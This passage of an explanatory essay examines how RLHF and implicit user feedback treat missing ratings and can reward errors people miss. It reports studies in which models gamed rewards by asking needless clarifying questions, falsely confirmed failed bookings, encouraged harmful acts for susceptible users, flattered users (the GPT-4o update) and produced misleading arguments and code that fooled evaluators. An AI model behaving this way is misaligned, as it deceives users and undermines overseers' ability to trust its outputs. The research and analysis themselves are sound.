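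If the learner assumes a false positive rate of 5% when the true rate is 60%, it will treat outputs that met with silence as 93% reliable, although 174 of the 776 are wrong. More feedback won't correct this if the reviewer keeps missing the same kind of error, just as more comparisons did not help with the lease.

All of this assumes that the evaluator looked at every output. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Kessler Faulkner and colleagues that allows for trainers who may not be paying attention. In the example, suppose the reviewer with the 5% false positive rate reads a random half of the outputs and says nothing about the rest. The chance that an output is correct, given silence, falls from 93% to 79%, about as low as if the reviewer had read everything and missed 60% of the errors. If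 the learner had a record of which outputs the reviewer read, it could put the chance of being correct at 93% for those that drew no comment and leave it at 70% for the unread ones.

### Twenty-six people watch Pac-Man

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tested different ways of interpreting silence, using feedback from real people. They asked 26 volunteers to watch recorded games of Pac-Man, in which a character collects food in a maze while avoiding a ghost. After each move the character paused, and the volunteer could press one key for "correct action", another for "bad action", or neither. On average, volunteers pressed neither key 30% of the time.

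Each volunteer first judged two videos with no instruction about silence. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups then judged the same two videos again, flipped left to right so they would look like new games.

The researchers gave each set of judgements to a program that learned from the game's own score and used the human feedback to guide its choice of moves. The program estimated the chance that a move was good as

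$$P_{\text{good}} = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

Δ is the number of "correct" presses minus the number of "bad" presses for that move in that situation, and C is the assumed chance that a press is right, which the researchers set at 0.7. With no feedback, the estimate is 50%. One "correct" press raises it to 70%, and a second to 84%. Reading silence as good amounts to adding a "correct" press that nobody made. The formula treats every press as independent, although Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that someone who misjudges a move once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

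When the volunteers had received no instruction about silence, the program learned better if it read their silence as good. The same was true when volunteers had been told that Pac-Man would take silence as bad. These results are evidence against Zhang and colleagues' summary of the study, which says that a learner must adjust its reading of silence to the instructions.

Cederborg and colleagues consider the obvious conclusion, that people stay silent when they approve, but also point out a serious confound. The experimenters had played the games in the videos themselves, and Pac-Man won some of them, whereas a program that moves at random almost always dies. Any rule that favoured the moves in the videos over untried ones would therefore have helped. To check this, the researchers set aside the volunteers' judgements and compared marking every move in the videos as good with marking every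 move as bad. Marking them all good worked significantly better. Reading silence as good may therefore have helped partly or wholly because the moves were good, much as the learner in the reviewer example was right 70% of the time when silence carried no information.

The instructions also had a surprising effect. Cederborg and colleagues measured the quality of each set of judgements by the program's average score over 1,000 games of learning, on two boards.

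| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 426 | 354 |
| Volunteers, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| Volunteers told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| Volunteers told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |
| Simulated evaluator with one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |

Telling people that Pac-Man would treat their silence as approval made their feedback less useful. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because the other group did the same amount of work and its scores barely changed. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may already tend to mean silence as approval, and that instructions about silence only disrupt this tendency.

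Another possible explanation is the wording of the instructions. Volunteers in the "silence means good" group were told to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, while the other group was told to save it for serious mistakes. The first group may have criticised adequate moves. The simulated evaluator also did this, because it recognised only one way to win and sometimes criticised moves that would have won by another route. Its scores are almost the same as the first group's, although this could be a coincidence. Each group also had only 13 people, and the paper's margins of error are calculated as if each person's 30 learning runs were separate observations, so they understate how much the results might change with different volunteers.

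### Feedback that depends on past performance

In Loftin and colleagues' model, an evaluator's response to an action depends on whether the action was right. People also consider what the learner usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided some green squares. After every step, the workers moved a slider between −50 (severe punishment) and 50 (generous reward), where zero meant "do nothing".

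The researchers scripted each dog's behaviour over three walks. On the first two, some dogs walked straight through the green squares, some avoided them but took a needlessly long route, and some took the best route. On the third, every dog took the long route. The workers' average response to the first step of that walk was mild praise (9.8) for dogs that had previously walked through the green, but criticism for dogs that had taken the long route all along (−18.3) and for those that had previously taken the best route (−10.8).

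MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people respond to improvement, and they describe this with the advantage function from reinforcement learning:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

An action's advantage is *Q* − *V*, where *Q* is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* and then behaving as usual, and *V* is the average value of behaving as usual from the start. Suppose a good action is worth 10 points and a poor one 4. A learner that chooses each half the time averages 7, so the good action has an advantage of 3. If the learner chooses the good action 90% of the time, its average rises to 9.4 and the advantage falls to 0.6. The advantage reaches zero when the learner always chooses the good action. MacGlashan and colleagues note that feedback based on advantage therefore fades as a good action becomes a habit, so silence late in training need not mean that the evaluator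 has changed their mind.

But the advantage is also zero for a learner that always chooses the poor action, since its average is then 4. An evaluator who followed the formula exactly would say nothing about a mistake the learner made every time. The workers gave −18.3 to dogs that had taken the long route on all three walks, although the formula predicts a response near zero. They seem to have compared each dog both with its own past and with the route it should have taken. The experiment is therefore good evidence that past performance affects feedback, but weaker evidence for this formula.

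Earlier studies had also found that people give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues accept that this could reflect either the learner's progress or the evaluator's fatigue. A tired evaluator may stay silent after a new mistake as well as after a familiar success.

Fading praise can undo what a learner has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid rewards to train a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still and the trainer gave it a single reward, but it then moved forward. Its learning method, TAMER, treated the single reward as a new, lower estimate of what staying still was worth. The researchers' own method avoids this because any positive reward strengthens an action and silence leaves it unchanged.

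Some people also change their strategy partway through a session. In the first of Loftin and colleagues' studies, about 85% of sessions used the same strategy in both halves. The most common change, in about 7% of sessions, was from reward-focused to balanced. One participant wrote, "I allowed for mistakes in the beginning because the dog was 'new'", and began to punish mistakes once the dog had learned the task. This person's silence could follow a mistake early in the session, but later it was more likely to mean that the dog had done nothing wrong. The published model gives each person fixed values of μ⁺ and μ⁻, so a learner that inferred the strategy from the first half of such a session could keep treating silence as disapproval in the second.

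## Missing feedback from users of deployed systems

Once a product is in use, its users become evaluators. Some click a thumb up or down. Others copy an answer, keep a suggested line of code, rephrase the question or leave. Developers call these unrated actions implicit feedback, because they infer users' opinions from them. Implicit feedback costs almost nothing to collect, and it comes from people who need the answer. But most interactions carry no rating, so a designer who wants to train on them has to decide what a missing rating means.

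A user's next message sometimes shows whether the previous reply satisfied them. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, a 2022 paper on learning from bad chatbot replies, describes a program that predicts user satisfaction. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on satisfied and dissatisfied users) was about 75% when given only the conversation and the reply, and about 95% when also given the user's next message. The next message helped less on data from a deployed chatbot whose users did not have to explain their complaints. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) applies the same idea to programmers' prompts and includes a "Cannot Judge" label for cases such as a user pasting in a new error message without comment. This evidence is unavailable when a user leaves without sending another message.

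### Accepted and retained code

Coding assistants get frequent feedback because programmers either use a suggestion or don't. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains a model called Tab to predict a programmer's next edit. The editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing a suggestion earns on average

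$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model Cursor trained with these methods made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes over the same number of requests, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). In that case, the improvement came mostly from not showing suggestions they would have ignored.

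Someone has to decide when an ignored suggestion counts as rejected. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a tutorial for an open-source training system, records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or does not press Tab to accept the suggestion within ten seconds. So a programmer who is still reading the suggestion at that point is recorded as having rejected it.

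Acceptance can also mislead in the other direction, because a programmer may accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. GitHub trains a related feature, which predicts edits, using rewards from a large model that grades suggestions against written criteria. It uses users' behaviour later, when it chooses which version to release by comparing how often they accept or hide each version's suggestions.

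*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. The company releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, trains the model on them and releases the next version, as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

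The same account describes two failures caused by how the reward treated missing data. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. A failed task received a negative reward but a discarded one received no reward at all, so training encouraged invalid commands on tasks where the model was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as negative examples.

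In the second failure, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it did not write. If a risky edit would earn −0.4 on average, asking a question that earned zero was the better choice, even when the request was clear. The share of responses with edits fell until the team noticed the drop in monitoring and changed the reward.

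### Answers that nobody copies

Many products record only a positive action, such as copying an answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method for this case, called ImplicitRM. They describe the record as a product:

$$Y = Y^{*} \cdot T$$

*Y*\* is 1 if the user liked the answer and 0 if not. *T* is 1 if the user is inclined to act on that opinion, and *Y* is 1 if the log shows that the user copied the answer. Users copy an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act on that opinion. As in the probability model of silence, people may have an opinion without expressing it, but here the chance that they express it, called the propensity, varies with the kind of answer. Users often copy a good factual answer into their notes, but they rarely copy a reply from a casual conversation, even if they enjoyed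 it very much.

*Y*\* and *T* each take two values, which gives four groups, and three of them look identical in the log. In the invented example below, users like 60% of factual answers and 60% of chat replies. The propensity to copy is 90% for factual answers and 5% for chat.

| Group | *Y*\* | *T* | *Y* | Share of uncopied factual answers | Share of uncopied chat replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
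| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 | 78% | 2% |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13% | 59% |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9% | 39% |

If *p* is the chance that the user liked an answer and *t* is the propensity, the chance that they liked an uncopied answer is

$$P(Y^{*}=1 \mid Y=0) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

This gives 13% for factual answers and 59% for chat replies. A learner that treated every uncopied answer as a failure would be wrong about most of the chat replies. Applying one average correction to all uncopied answers would overrate the factual answers and underrate the chat replies.

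ImplicitRM estimates *p* and *t* together, using two small neural networks on top of a language model that stays fixed. In each round, it uses the current estimates to calculate how likely each answer is to belong to each of the four groups, then trains the networks on those probabilities as partial labels. In the example, the preference network treats an uncopied chat reply as 0.59 liked and 0.41 disliked, while the propensity network treats it as 0.02 active and 0.98 passive. The preference network is then used as the reward model.

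Wang and colleagues prove that this training objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are right, meaning that on average it equals the objective they would get from users' true preferences. Most of the difficulty is in getting those probabilities right. A log shows how often users copy an answer, which depends only on the product of *p* and *t*. Users copy an answer 8% of the time if 80% of them like it and the propensity is 10%, but also if 10% like it and the propensity is 80%. To tell these cases apart, the method has to rely on patterns across many answers and on what the underlying language model already represents about them.

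The researchers tested the method on implicit feedback simulated from three datasets with explicit ratings. They divided the answers into liked and disliked, hid some of the positive labels, and measured how well each method recovered the original labels. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in the original labels that the predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
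|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every blank as a dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best competing method on each dataset | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Treating blanks as dislikes is clearly a poor rule, but older methods already recover much of what it loses, so ImplicitRM's advantage over them is smaller. The simulation also omits the problem that motivated the method, which is that some kinds of prompt, such as casual conversation in the paper's example, make users less likely to copy an answer they like. In the simulation, the chance that a user acts depends on whether they liked the answer, not on the kind of prompt, and the researchers then hide or reveal positive labels at random. A test on real copying logs, with a separate survey of what the users thought, would be more convincing.

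### When only complaints count

Other products have the opposite problem. They record complaints and count everything else as success. Intercom, a customer-service company, sells an AI agent called Fin and charges businesses $0.99 for each "resolution". A customer can confirm a resolution by saying that the answer helped. If the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, Intercom counts an "assumed resolution" and charges for that too, even if the customer left in frustration. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, and it does not count silence as a resolution if Fin's last message was a clarifying question.

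In the notation above, the log now contains complaints, (1 − *Y*\*) · *T*. Suppose 60% of customers are satisfied and 30% of the rest ask for more help. Then 12% of all customers complain and the other 88% count as resolved, although only 68% of those are satisfied. If the share of dissatisfied customers who ask again fell from 30% to 10%, the resolution rate would rise to 96% even though no more customers were satisfied. Training on that rate could therefore reward answers that make asking again seem pointless, as well as answers that solve the problem.

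It is hard to tell from outside how often this happens at Intercom. In a post on the company's forum, *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* (2026), one customer complained that many conversations assumed to be resolved had not solved the problem, but a single post can't establish a rate. VentureBeat reports that Intercom trained its Fin Apex 1.0 model with reinforcement learning based on "real resolution outcomes", but doesn't say whether assumed resolutions were rewarded. The training also aimed to teach the model to recognise customers who are still frustrated, which would help with some of those who say nothing. For the next version, Fin's website advertises 8.6% more *confirmed* resolutions, a stricter measure.

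A designer could adapt ImplicitRM to complaints by swapping the roles of liking and disliking, but a log of complaints is as ambiguous as a log of copies.

### Satisfied users with wrong answers

Even if a method solved this problem and recovered every user's opinion perfectly, the tenant from the earlier example could still copy the wrong notice period into a letter to the landlord. Because the log records a copy, ImplicitRM places the answer in the positive and active group with certainty. The tenant did like the answer, even though it is wrong. Wang and colleagues call *Y*\* the "ground-truth" preference, but it is the user's actual opinion, which corresponds to the human reward and not to the true reward.

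If the tenant is satisfied with a wrong answer and closes the window without giving feedback, interpreting that silence more accurately can make matters worse. A learner that correctly infers satisfaction would raise the answer's score, while one that treats missing feedback as dislike would lower it, if only by accident. Correcting a complaint log doesn't help either, because this tenant has no complaint.

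Time can expose some of these errors. Retained code is a better signal than accepted code because a programmer may accept code, run it, see it crash and delete it. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about Composer, arguing that real users are less forgiving than benchmarks and that a reward which captures what users want must lead to a better model. That is reasonable for a bug that stops the program, but a security hole that nobody has found stays in the code and counts as a success. The tenant will learn of the amendment when the landlord objects, but by then the conversation is over and probably nobody will connect the objection to the answer. Even an explicit confirmation can come too early, as a customer points out in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026).

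Users can also approve of conversations that don't benefit them, even when they have missed no factual error. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations on Claude.ai for signs that the assistant might weaken users' control over their own lives in ways they would regret. Users gave conversations with these signs a thumbs-up more often than average. The paper acknowledges that some people may want to defer to an assistant, so the higher ratings don't prove that users misjudged their own interests.

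### Training on simulated users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a model on this kind of approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used language models to play its users and rate its replies. They then trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process. Their training method needs only a good or bad label for each conversation, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data better than methods that need two answers to the same prompt.

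In one of four settings, a user asked for help with a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often told them that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. A real traveller might not discover that the confirmation was false until they reached the airport, long after rating the conversation.

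In another setting, users discussed personal problems with the model, and some would approve if it encouraged them to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the trained model gave it to those users and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. It identified those users from cues in the background information about each user. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would find few problems.

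The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in safety training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model then steered users away from booking more often, which is harder to recognise as a fault. Scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often changed little or not at all after the training.

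No real people took part, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected bad behaviour to earn good ratings. The experiments show how training exploits a weakness in feedback, but not how common that weakness is. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that real users often would not reward harmful encouragement, and they call their setup for another task, giving advice on risky decisions, unrealistic. The booking task rests on the milder assumptions that people dislike hearing that a booking has failed and usually can't see what the software did. Its result is the most relevant to missed errors, because the false confirmation earned approval only while the user could not check it.

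### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after that paper, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI released over two days from 24 April 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and the use of more recent data.

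OpenAI had tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Because the update combined several changes, we can't tell from this episode how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

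OpenAI's tests before release gave little warning. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so an answer that pleased users without helping them could do well in both training and the test. OpenAI's release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and others were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the positive results, and it released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

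By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback helped reveal the fault, presumably because some people recognised the flattery and objected to it.

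OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over such problems even when A/B tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That could help with flattery, which users may tire of, but it would help less with a wrong notice period unless the tenant discovers the mistake and reports it.

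## Whether training favours the errors people miss

A broader worry than the one Williams and colleagues tested is that ordinary training on human judgements selects for the mistakes that people overlook. The argument has four premises:

1. Evaluators accept some wrong outputs.
2. They accept some kinds of wrong output more often than others.
3. The reward model learns from their judgements which kinds these are.
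4. Training against the reward model makes those kinds more common.

If all four hold, a model's remaining errors become harder to notice, even though nobody intended this and the model isn't trying to fool anyone. Similarly, a gardener who pulls up every weed they recognise is left with weeds that look like the crop.

### Harder to notice, or more common?

The argument can support two conclusions. One is that the errors a model still makes after training are harder to notice than those it made before. The other is that the model now makes more unnoticed errors than it did before. An invented example shows how one can be true without the other.

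Before training, 60% of a model's answers are right, 30% contain an obvious error and 10% contain a subtle one. Evaluators reject the obvious errors and accept everything else, so the reward model scores obvious errors at 0 and all other answers at 2. Under the RLHF objective given earlier, the ideal trained policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so they add up to one. With β = 1, this raises the ratio of accepted answers to obvious errors by a factor of about 7.4. The last row of the table differs only in that some evaluators catch some of the subtle errors, so right answers score 3.

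| | Right | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Subtle errors as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Subtle errors score as well as right answers | 81% | 5.5% | 13.5% | 71% |
| Right answers score one point more | 92% | 2.3% | 5.6% | 71% |

In both trained models, 71% of the errors are subtle. Subtle errors have become more common in the first model but about half as common as before in the second. The first conclusion therefore follows from almost any training that removes the errors people notice, and it can be true of a model that has improved a great deal.

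The second conclusion needs a further condition, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved for unwanted behaviour in general. Let *p* be the share of outputs that show the behaviour before training, *m*₁ the average of e^(r/β) over those outputs, and *m*₀ the average over all the others. Training then changes the share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

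The behaviour spreads exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. For subtle errors in the example, *m*₁ is 7.4 in both cases, but *m*₀ is 5.3 in the first and 13.7 in the second. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also matters. If the starting model almost never makes the error, this factor is close to zero and training has very little to select from.

### Misleading, sycophantic and deceptive outputs

Researchers have several terms for outputs that earn approval they don't deserve, and the terms make different claims about the model.

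| Term | Meaning | In the lease example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The output is wrong, but nothing about it hides the error | The model overlooks the amendment and says two months |
| Misleading output | The output gives evaluators a false belief about its quality, whether or not anything intended this | The answer quotes the main clause so neatly that the evaluator assumes the whole lease agrees |
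| Sycophancy | The model endorses the user's view even when it is wrong | The tenant writes "I think it's two months" and the model agrees |
| Reward hacking | The model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for | The model learns that a friendly tone and a quotation earn points, and gets more notice periods wrong |
| Deception | The model knowingly gives false information or leaves out something crucial | The model has registered the amendment and leaves it out |

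The definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse and colleagues, as reported in Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026). The definition of deception follows OpenAI's o1 system card, which *When Your AIs Deceive You* quotes. Shapira and colleagues count an answer as sycophantic only if the user has signalled a false belief and the model endorses it, which excludes mistakes due to incompetence alone.

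One output can fit several rows, but none of the terms implies all the others. Wen and colleagues give the example of a boat in a video game that earned points by circling and repeatedly hitting the same target. That was reward hacking, but anyone watching could see that the boat was not playing properly. Sycophancy, which led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update, can also be obvious to other people when the user who enjoys it doesn't notice.

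Sycophancy can also interfere with checking. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers in 4–11% of cases, although the question contained no information about the answer. An evaluator who asks this question to check an answer therefore can't assume that a changed answer means the first one was wrong.

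Deception is the hardest of these five to establish. If people accept more wrong answers after training, the outputs have become more misleading, but a claim of deception also needs evidence that the model had internally represented the correct answer.

### From evaluators' habits to the reward model

The experiments with freelancers, teachers and radiologists already support the first premise well. The second premise is that acceptance follows a pattern, and crowdworkers' leniency towards assertive answers is one example. Wen and colleagues found another when they watched programmers check code in a pilot study. The programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers then tried to imitate them with a crude rule that accepts any program that passes the two easiest tests for its problem. The rule's verdicts predicted the evaluators'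 verdicts better than the program's actual correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 against 0.49, and nearly as well as another evaluator's verdicts did (0.63).

The third premise is less certain. A reward model can learn to favour one kind of answer over another only from comparisons between the two, as the wrong answers about the lease showed. Shapira and colleagues prove that which kind an ideal reward model favours depends on the average log-odds of the evaluators' choices in these mixed comparisons, so a few decisive judgements can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, evaluators prefer an answer that agrees with the user's mistake 60% of the time. In the tenth, the mistake is so plain that they prefer the correction 99% of the time. Each of the nine contributes log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the tenth contributes log(0.01/0.99), or about −4.60. The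 average is −0.09, so the reward model favours correction even though evaluators chose agreement more often than not. The proof assumes that a Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the evaluators' preferences exactly, which may not be true of real preferences.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score responses higher when they endorse a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief to each, such as a suggested answer. For every question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions, while the corrections scored higher for the majority.

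The same experiment supports the fourth premise. The researchers drew several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest, a simple substitute for training known as best-of-N. Drawing more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward model scored endorsement higher, and more truthful on the others. Selection amplifies whatever earns high scores, so whether it makes answers more truthful depends on how well the scores track the truth. However, sycophancy is relatively easy to label, and the experiment doesn't measure whether people become worse at catching errors in the selected answers.

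### A reading task and a programming task

Wen and colleagues measured this directly, using about 150 hours of work by human evaluators. They call the effect they were looking for "U-Sophistry". The U stands for "unintended", because in some other experiments researchers prompt or train a model to mislead.

In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose one of two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a competition-style problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test in a suite averaging 34 tests. The starting models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters each.

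The researchers used three training rewards. For reading, one reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments in an earlier study of debate, and a second, more general one learned from public votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers had too little human data to train a reward model, so they used the rule about the two easiest tests.

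The 35 reading evaluators were native English speakers hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could read the passage as they worked. The 10 programming evaluators were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had trained a larger group and dropped people who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

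| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, and in the first, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The reading task had just two options, so both versions must have picked the same wrong one, and the increase in false positives on that task must come from the arguments.

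Evaluators worked as hard after RLHF as before. They used their full three minutes on the reading task, and on programs they spent slightly longer (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading settings and for nine of the ten programmers, though with so few programmers the last result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

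The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but before RLHF the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and some arguments defended one option and then the other. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more plausible and the arguments were more consistent. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

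The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. It also avoided obvious mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. On one problem, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full test suite but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the suite but passed every test the evaluator thought of.

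As a control, the researchers trained the same models on the true reward. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. The flaws in the training reward were therefore probably responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. A similar probe had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. The new probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. This result doesn't settle whether the model was deceptive, because the model may have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong, or the probe may have missed a sign of a different kind.

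### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how much the experiment shows about ordinary RLHF. They ran the published code for the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original, the training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, always A or always B. The starting model had already answered B 88.5% of the time.

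The code cut each story to roughly its first 482 tokens before giving it to the model. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions, and it judged that 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples did not. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could not check a quotation or a claim about the plot against the story.

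On most questions the model could only guess, and the reward model could score arguments only by how they sounded. Chandna and colleagues conclude that this set-up nearly forced the model to become persuasive. They class it with the experiments that induce misleading behaviour on purpose, which Wen and colleagues had contrasted with their own work.

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique that flaws in the reward were part of the design, because they wanted to see what training on weak supervision does to human evaluators. They say they neither instructed the model to deceive nor rewarded deception as such, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They add that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They stand by the word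 "unintended" but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper never mentions these choices, which is nearly right. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the judges in the earlier debate study, which the reply cites as a precedent, had help that this reward model lacked, including a tool that verified quotations.

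The comparison with a hurried evaluator is partly fair, since the tenant's evaluator also approved an answer without seeing the amendment. But the human evaluators in the experiment had three minutes and the passage on screen, so they could check at least some quotations. A reward model with no access to the story can't check any, which makes it closer to someone who marks a book report without having opened the book.

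Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with three changes. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy and the training reward now rose together, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original training, accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

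Their explanation is weaker than this result suggests. They write that the missing and shortened stories were entirely responsible for the reward hacking, but when they brought back both faults and kept the new model and prompts, accuracy dropped to near chance and the reward hacking did not return. The new model or the new prompts must therefore have been enough to remove it. They did not test which, partly because each run with full stories occupied eight expensive processors for about three days. They reasonably argue that the original finding is fragile either way, but that does not show that the faulty stories were entirely responsible.

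Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall while the training reward rises, whereas Wen and colleagues' hypothesis requires only that approval rises without a matching gain in accuracy. A model stuck near chance could still have become more convincing, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the part of the study with human evaluators. In their successful run, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and nobody measured how many of those errors evaluators would have accepted. As in the invented example, the model could have become much more accurate while its remaining errors became harder to catch.

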